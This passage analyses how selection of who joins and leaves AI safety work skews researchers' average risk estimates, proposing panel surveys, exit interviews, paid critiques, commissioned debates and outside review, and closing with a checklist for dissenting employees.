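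A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), deliberately did not ask for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 5.3% finished it. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%.

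O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention politicians and the media give existential risk. The figure does show that few researchers put extinction first, but it is weak evidence of their risk estimates. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance may still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which are nearly certain to affect somebody. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think it presumes that researchers have privileged access to the future and hides how unsure they are. That is a reasonable complaint about how people use the answers, but without numbers nobody can calculate an average or how far it has moved.

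The best-known source of risk estimates from AI researchers in general is a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors by the research group AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean three times the median implies that a minority with high estimates accounts for much of the total, as in the invented field, so the mean would be sensitive to which of those people stayed. The audience at the public event, held at Harvard University, had a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, which shows how much self-selection can shift an average.

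| Survey | Responses | Asked for a probability? | Followed people over time? | Asked leavers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk | 44 of about 117 | Yes | No | Some who had left OpenAI |
| 2023 AI Impacts survey | 1,321 for the question above | Yes | Not the same people | Not as a group |
| Field | 111 of 1,090 | No | No, only before and after a short reading | Not as a group |
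| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 of 99,516 | No | No | Not as a group |
| February 2026 meeting | 59 | Yes | No | No |

Surveys that sample from lists of paper authors may reach people whom surveys of safety organisations miss, such as someone who wrote a safety paper in 2021 and now does capabilities work. But unless the survey also asks about past jobs, analysts can't distinguish that person from the thousands who never worked on safety.

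### Whether the sceptics left or never joined

Safety researchers could have high risk estimates on average even if no sceptic had ever quit, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely apply for jobs reducing it. The formula also works for entry, with *s* as the share who join.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the example came from a pool of 10,000 researchers, of whom 8,000 say 2%, 1,600 say 10% and 400 say 50%. The pool's mean is 5.2%. If 5% of the first group, 25% of the second and 50% of the third join the field, the result is the example's starting mix of 400, 400 and 200 people. Entry has then raised the mean by 9.6 points, nearly twice as much as five years of exits add later. These rates are invented, like the others, but it seems likely that people's opinions affect whether they enter the field more than whether they leave it after several years of training and friendships.

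Whether the skew comes from who joins or who leaves affects both the choice of remedy and how far to discount the experts' average. Treating sceptical staff better might keep more of them from leaving, but it can't bring in people who never considered applying. People who joined because the arguments seemed strong may have judged them correctly, so a high average among entrants doesn't prove bias. But if people who have studied the subject for years leave whenever they become less worried, the field loses informed opinions.

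Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the arguments unconvincing might stop reading early and never learn the vocabulary. The survey gave some participants a short reading on AI risk, but a few minutes of reading can't reproduce the effects of years of choosing what to study.

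Selection can also lower the average estimate. Some alarmed people refuse to join AI companies, and others, like Jacob Coxon, resign from them. If we reverse the first set of exit rates, 5% of the people who put the risk at 2% leave each year, as do 20% of those who put it at 50%. After five years, the mean falls from 14.8% to 10.2% and the median from 10% to 2%. A company could therefore come to look calmer without anyone there becoming less worried.

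The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers slight evidence of this, since researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But people may also become less worried after they join a firm, or may say so out of loyalty. Many concerned people have also stayed. More than 1,000 of them signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a "real risk" of AI outrunning human control. Signing required no particular risk estimate, so the letter can't be used to calculate a company average, but it makes it hard to believe that most of the worried staff have left.

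When someone moves between the two kinds of employer, the average risk estimate can rise at both. If a nonprofit's staff average 30% and a company's staff average 10%, a person whose estimate is 20% is below the nonprofit's average and above the company's, so moving from the nonprofit to the company raises both averages. The average across the two organisations combined stays the same, because nobody has changed their mind or left the field. A funder who saw estimates rise at both places might easily mistake this for independent confirmation that the danger had grown.

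### A panel study that could tell these apart

A panel study asks the same people the same questions repeatedly. The closest existing example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first time the organisers repeated a question from the first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040, which makes it possible to see how individuals' answers changed.

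Murphy and colleagues, however, chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so their panel would not include a junior engineer who leaves a safety team after 18 months. To measure how far people's risk estimates affect who leaves, researchers would have to ask new recruits at safety organisations for their estimates when they join and every year afterwards, including after they leave. They should also survey applicants who turned down a job, as a partial check on whether risk estimates affect who joins.

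With those answers, anyone could split a change in the field's average exactly:

- The effect of exit is the stayers' old average minus everyone's old average.
- The effect of updating is the stayers' new average minus their old one.
- The effect of entry is everyone's new average minus the stayers' new average.

In the first invented field, departures raise the mean estimate from 14.8% to 19.8%. Then 66 of the most worried people lower their estimates to 10%, which brings the mean back to 14.8%, and 1,000 newcomers who average 9.2% bring it down to 11.1%. Two separate surveys would show only the net fall of 3.7 points, and a reader might conclude that unusually many sceptics had stayed. The panel would show that departures had raised the average by five points.

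People's risk estimates from before they leave are the most valuable ones, because they could help test whether people adopt convenient opinions, as the Mechanize founders were suspected of doing. If people's estimates fall a year before they move to capabilities work, the change of belief may have contributed to the move, but if the estimates fall a year after, the new job more likely changed the belief. A survey that reached people only once, after they had moved, couldn't distinguish these cases.

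The risk question should specify the event and the deadline. It should also ask for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress, so that changes in how fast people expect AI to advance aren't mistaken for changes in how dangerous they think it is. Respondents in 2021 warned that their numbers were unstable, so asking a random part of the panel again after a month would show how much of a yearly change is noise. The questionnaire should also ask whether people have told colleagues about any disagreement, what other job they could realistically get, and, if they changed jobs, why.

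An outside group would have to hold the answers and give employers only totals. People with high risk estimates, like sceptics, can be tempted to adjust their answers. One respondent to an earlier survey of the field admitted feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions where respected colleagues might say 10%, for fear of making the community look odd.

The panel would also lose members, a problem survey researchers call attrition. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) reviews it for studies of older people. Attrition is especially awkward here because people who have left safety work are the most likely to ignore an email about it. Organisers should pay members for their time and collect personal email addresses at the start, since work addresses stop working when people leave their jobs. If someone stops answering,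 organisers can still check public profiles to see whether that person has changed jobs, then use their earlier estimates to calculate the effect of their exit.

A panel of modest size could detect a large effect. With about 200 sceptics and 200 of their colleagues, it would have an 80% chance of detecting, within one year, that 20% of sceptics leave compared with 10% of colleagues. The same chance of distinguishing 8% from 7% would require about 11,000 people in each group, probably more than the whole field employs. Following the same people for five years would only reduce that to about 2,600 in each group. But a one-point gap would hardly change the average risk estimate, so missing it would do little harm.

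The best time to start a panel survey of risk estimates is soon, because many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring. Recording their estimates before then could show whether those who leave once they have the money were the least worried or the most worried.

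## Keeping critics in the argument when they can easily leave

Hirschman observed in his 1970 book that how much people complain depends partly on whether anyone has invented easy and effective ways to do it. That is encouraging for a research director, who can't lower what Anthropic pays and usually can't match it. An employer can still reduce the time and risk that arguing involves for a dissenter (*c* in the decision model) and raise the chance that the argument changes a decision (*q*). It can even make arguing rewarding, as Hirschman later said voice sometimes is, by paying for criticism or promoting people who are good at it.

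### The garment-factory experiment

In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), the economists Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham tested a cheap channel for complaints in clothing factories in the Indian state of Karnataka. The factories belonged to Shahi Exports, the country's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. In May 2016 the economists asked workers at 12 factory units how much they expected their monthly pay to rise in June, when the firm makes its yearly adjustment to the legal minimum wage. The workers expected about $23 more on average, but everyone got about $6.

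A few weeks later, 916 of the study's 1,871 workers, picked at random, got an invitation to a 15-minute survey about their jobs. The interviewers, who didn't work for Shahi, explained that the answers were confidential and that the firm wanted to know how satisfied its workers were. More than half of those who answered were dissatisfied with their pay, and over a fifth said that people held mistakes against them.

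Workers in the survey group were 20% less likely to quit over the following months. By the end of November about 18% of all the workers had left, and the share was 2.8 percentage points lower in the survey group. The effect came mostly from the quarter of workers most disappointed by their pay rise, and the survey had no detectable effect on workers who got what they expected. The survey also reduced absence more among workers who were more disappointed. For each extra $10 between the expected and the actual rise, it cut the share of working days missed by a further 0.9 percentage points. The exercise cost about $3,500, and Adhvaryu and colleagues estimate that it saved the firm about $7,200 in recruitment and training.

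Shahi's managers saw the results only after the study had ended, so the survey can't have kept workers by prompting the firm to fix anything. Workers may have stayed because they liked being asked or expected improvements later. A survey can therefore keep people in their jobs even if their employer learns nothing from it. This should be a little worrying for a research director who wants to hear sceptical arguments as well as keep sceptical staff.

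The 20% figure is also uncertain. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis plan in advance, and the average effect on quitting is no longer statistically significant if they leave out workers' personal characteristics, chiefly how long each had been at the firm. Adhvaryu and colleagues also cite a natural experiment in Finland in which giving workers seats on company boards had no effect on how many left.

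More importantly for Hirschman's theory, the experiment tested whether voice reduces exit. Testing whether easy exit reduces voice would require varying the job offers workers receive. The workers also complained about pay and conditions, not about a belief they thought mistaken.

### Anonymous estimates once a year

An employer could survey all its staff anonymously every year about their risk estimates. Unlike the panel study, the survey wouldn't follow individuals, so it would need only a short form and a few hours' work from someone outside management. Its main use would be to show sceptics who keep quiet that some colleagues share their view, for example that four other people in the office also put the risk at 2%.

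Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety company, published a survey of its own staff. Among 23 respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction was 70%, and the mean was 59%. One forum reader objected that the results shouldn't change outsiders' minds, because the company's founder put the chance of doom at around 90% and organisations attract people who agree with their leaders. That seems right, but the results could still be useful inside the company. A mean so far below the median suggests that a few people gave much lower answers than the rest, and a director could invite the whole staff to discuss why.

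Anonymity is hard to keep in small groups. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a discussion of the 2021 survey, gives separate averages for the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer. Any four of them could have worked out the fifth person's answer by sharing their own. The organiser's write-up, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, also points readers to an anonymised spreadsheet of respondents' caveats, and colleagues can often recognise each other's writing. An outside collector could avoid both problems by withholding comments and reporting only broad ranges, for groups of at least ten.

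If staff don't trust the survey, fewer will answer it each year, or their answers will cluster around the director's estimate. A worse sign is if several people leave and tell friends they had long thought the danger was small, though nobody ever gave a low estimate in the survey.

### Exit interviews and a paid case for leaving

Exit interviews tend to cover pay and managers. A safety organisation could also ask departing staff how their risk estimates have changed since they joined, and whether they told anyone. This takes perhaps an hour. It comes too late to keep anybody, but it can bring out disagreements that people would otherwise have left without mentioning, so that colleagues can answer them.

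A departing employee who needs a reference will politely talk about new opportunities in an exit interview instead of criticising the organisation. The interviewer should therefore come from outside and ask the same questions again a year later. If the two sets of answers differ a lot, the first interview isn't getting candid answers. No AI safety organisation seems to have published results from such interviews, so it is hard to say how candid people would be.

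An hour's conversation won't produce a careful argument, which is a reason to pay departing employees to write one. The decision model gives a rough idea of the price. In the invented example, a sceptic would value persuading colleagues at $40,000 and has a 5% chance of doing so after leaving, so arguing is worth $2,000 to them. If they value the time and effort of writing a serious case at $30,000, the employer has to offer at least $28,000, which is a little over four weeks' pay for someone on $350,000 a year.

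Finding a senior colleague with a week to write a proper reply may be harder than finding the money. Leaders at the February 2026 meeting broadly agreed that the field is short of talent, not funding. If nobody replies, the payment achieves little, so an employer should name the person who will answer before the leaver starts writing. It should also agree with the leaver in advance on what can become public, since the two documents Mrinank Sharma wrote at Anthropic remain confidential.

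Payment usually makes an opinion look bought, but less so here, because the employer would be paying for a case against its own view. The more likely problem is that some departing employees will write something perfunctory for the money. One good essay would justify paying for a few thin ones, but if all of them are thin after several years, the employer should stop paying.

### Commissioned debates

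Funders have tried this more than any of the other measures. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Joe Carlsmith's draft report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Carlsmith published 12 of the reviews with some replies. The reviewers, who included David Thorstad, disagreed widely. Nate Soares of MIRI put the probability of the catastrophe Carlsmith describes above 77%, while the philosopher Christian Tarsney put it at 3.5%.

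Two of the reviewers stayed anonymous, including a software engineer on an AI research team. That engineer is much closer than a tenured professor to the kind of person who might otherwise leave without saying anything, and anonymity is easy to offer.

Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 for "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review the same report and make their own forecasts. A small nonprofit couldn't spend that much, but a few written reviews would cost far less.

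The Forecasting Research Institute went further in April and May 2023 by having the two sides work together. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of reading and discussion did not bring them close to agreement.

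Most of the disagreement remained after long exposure to the other side's case, which suggests that these people didn't disagree merely because they had read different things. That doesn't make the exercise a failure. A debate of this kind has failed if, at the end, neither side can state the other's argument in a form the other accepts, or name an observation that would favour one of them.

The larger problem is finding sceptics. Most of the institute's sceptics were superforecasters, and none of them risked a job in AI safety by taking part. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a public collaboration between a safety researcher and a sceptic, one person replied that few sceptics would care enough to engage seriously. If the same two sceptics appear at every debate, the organisers are probably not reaching the quieter ones. A good test for any such event, suggested by a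 critic of the February 2026 meeting, is whether the organisers invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each camp.

### Access for people who have left

An employer can let former staff attend seminars and comment on drafts. This should keep *q*, the chance of persuading colleagues, from falling so far when someone leaves. For example, a sceptic might value persuading colleagues at 80 and put the effort of arguing at 5. If the chance of success is 10% before leaving, the expected benefit of arguing is 8, so the sceptic argues. If leaving halves that chance, the expected benefit drops to 4, which is less than the effort, and the sceptic goes quiet.

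Confidentiality is the main difficulty. A safety nonprofit can't show unpublished tests to someone who now trains models for a company it evaluates, so it could share only papers nearly ready for publication. Friendliness toward people who leave may also offend donors. When Epoch AI publicly wished the founders of Mechanize well, at least one forum user took it as a tacit endorsement of the company.

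The scheme fails if former staff don't use their access, which is easy to check. If none of them comments for a year, the employer could send each person one draft and ask a specific question about it. Formal schemes like this appear to be rare in AI safety, at least for people who left as sceptics.

### Whether to hire for agreement

All these measures depend on an organisation wanting sceptics. After Mechanize launched, some people in AI safety concluded that the field should be more careful about hiring them.

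Chris Leong, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that hiring people empowers them, so an employer should consider what they might do with their skills and contacts after they leave. Leong accepted that forecasting groups benefit from varied opinions, and that others in the field benefit from talking freely with these groups. But this works only if staff who are less worried about AI risk don't use what they learn to speed up AI. When some of them do, people share less with the group, and funders have a reason to give it less money.

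Another commenter worried that if optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, the market rewards their side of the argument whether or not it is right. This is a fair concern, though people who live on grants from worried donors face a similar but milder pressure to stay worried.

The opposing case is simplest for forecasters. An organisation that hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon will produce forecasts that repeat the belief it hired for. Jaime Sevilla made a similar point about Epoch, where he thought a range of views was important for working out what will happen.

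In the invented field of 1,000 people, the mean risk estimate is 14.8%. If employers had refused to hire the 400 people who put the risk at 2%, the mean would have been 23.3% from the first day. That is a bigger shift than five years of uneven departures produced.

Leong denied wanting to hire only people who expect rapid progress, and endorsed a compromise drafted by ChatGPT. Employers would accept any beliefs but clearly prohibit certain conduct, such as founding a company that undermines the organisation's mission. A critic replied that contracts prohibiting this would be onerous and probably illegal, and that a social norm strong enough to work would drive away the nonconformists it was supposed to accommodate. Others pointed out that some people expect slow progress and still oppose speeding it up, so accepting varied beliefs and preventing such conduct aren't completely incompatible.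 But recruiting only from that group would exclude people who think the danger is small.

Screening also can't catch people who change their minds later, as Sevilla did, and researchers who follow the evidence should sometimes do that. If staff know that their employer hires for agreement, those whose estimates fall have reason to hide it. A promotion ceiling has a similar effect. One person who had run a small safety group described having to choose between applicants who shared its values and applicants whose chances of promotion would be severely limited. Anyone hired from the second group would have good reason to watch for other jobs.

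Whether a group should screen its staff for beliefs probably depends on its work. A group that campaigns for a pause in AI development can reasonably expect its staff to want one. But a group that sells forecasts can't do its job if everyone starts with the same answer, and it would do better to write narrow rules about unpublished data and conflicts of interest.

Donors could help by making clear from the start that a grant is for gathering evidence, whatever conclusion it supports. One commenter asked whether Epoch, which had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, should offer to return unspent donations if its views had changed since then. A political campaign that switched sides ought to consider doing so. But unless the donor had made the grant's purpose clear, the same rule would make a research organisation lose money for changing its mind.

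### What outside reviewers could add

Dissenters can also address people other than colleagues and donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field's ideas get too little scrutiny because it has built its own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work. Researchers often live with, date and work with one another. The article's publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the criticism doesn't come from a hostile outsider.

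Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims) with experiments from about 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language. It argues that concerned researchers may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, much as the ape researchers did. A reviewer with no friends in the field would find it easier to make that criticism. Through peer review, a sceptic also reaches readers who don't know them and gets a publication that counts with future employers even if it persuades nobody.

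Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding peer-reviewed publication. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that they tended to tell him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Journals can be much slower. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), which covers the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, appeared in a journal issue some two and a half years after the participants had finished. The quality of reviews is also uneven, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT.

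Companies also screen their staff's work before any outside reviewer sees it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard there than claims about its downsides. If so, staff at such a company who doubt the risks of AI may find it easier to publish than colleagues who worry about them.

A safety organisation could get much of the benefit without waiting for a journal. It could pay two specialists from outside the field to review each major report within a fortnight, then publish their reviews alongside it. At a few thousand dollars each, the reviews would cost much less than the superforecasters did. The organisation should suspect that it picked friendly reviewers if a year of reviews never changes a conclusion.

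### A checklist for the dissenter

Insiders who disagree with an institution often have to choose between quiet persuasion and public protest. A 2024 study by Pinckney and Trilling of campaigns against democratic backsliding found that institutions moved towards democracy about 39% of the time when a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to them. Campaigns that relied on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. The sample was small, the finding is only a correlation, and research offices differ from governments. But talking privately first takes little effort, and the critic can still publish an essay later.

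1. Speak before you start looking for another job. Once you have an offer, colleagues may think it explains your opinion.
2. Write down your estimate, the event and deadline it refers to, and what evidence would change your mind.
3. Talk first to someone who can change a decision. Then send a memo of a page or two, and ask for a written reply by a particular date.
4. If a direct argument could cost you your job or visa, offer an anonymous review instead, or ask a colleague who is harder to dismiss to raise the point.
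5. Before resigning, check your contract for limits on criticism and confidential information, and find out when your shares vest. Pay a lawyer to read it if much money is involved.
6. While you still work there, get written permission for anything you want to publish later.
7. Ask your new employer, before you sign, whether you may go on writing about AI risk and who has to approve it.
8. Find one former colleague who will read what you send and answer it, and give them an email address that will still work after you leave.
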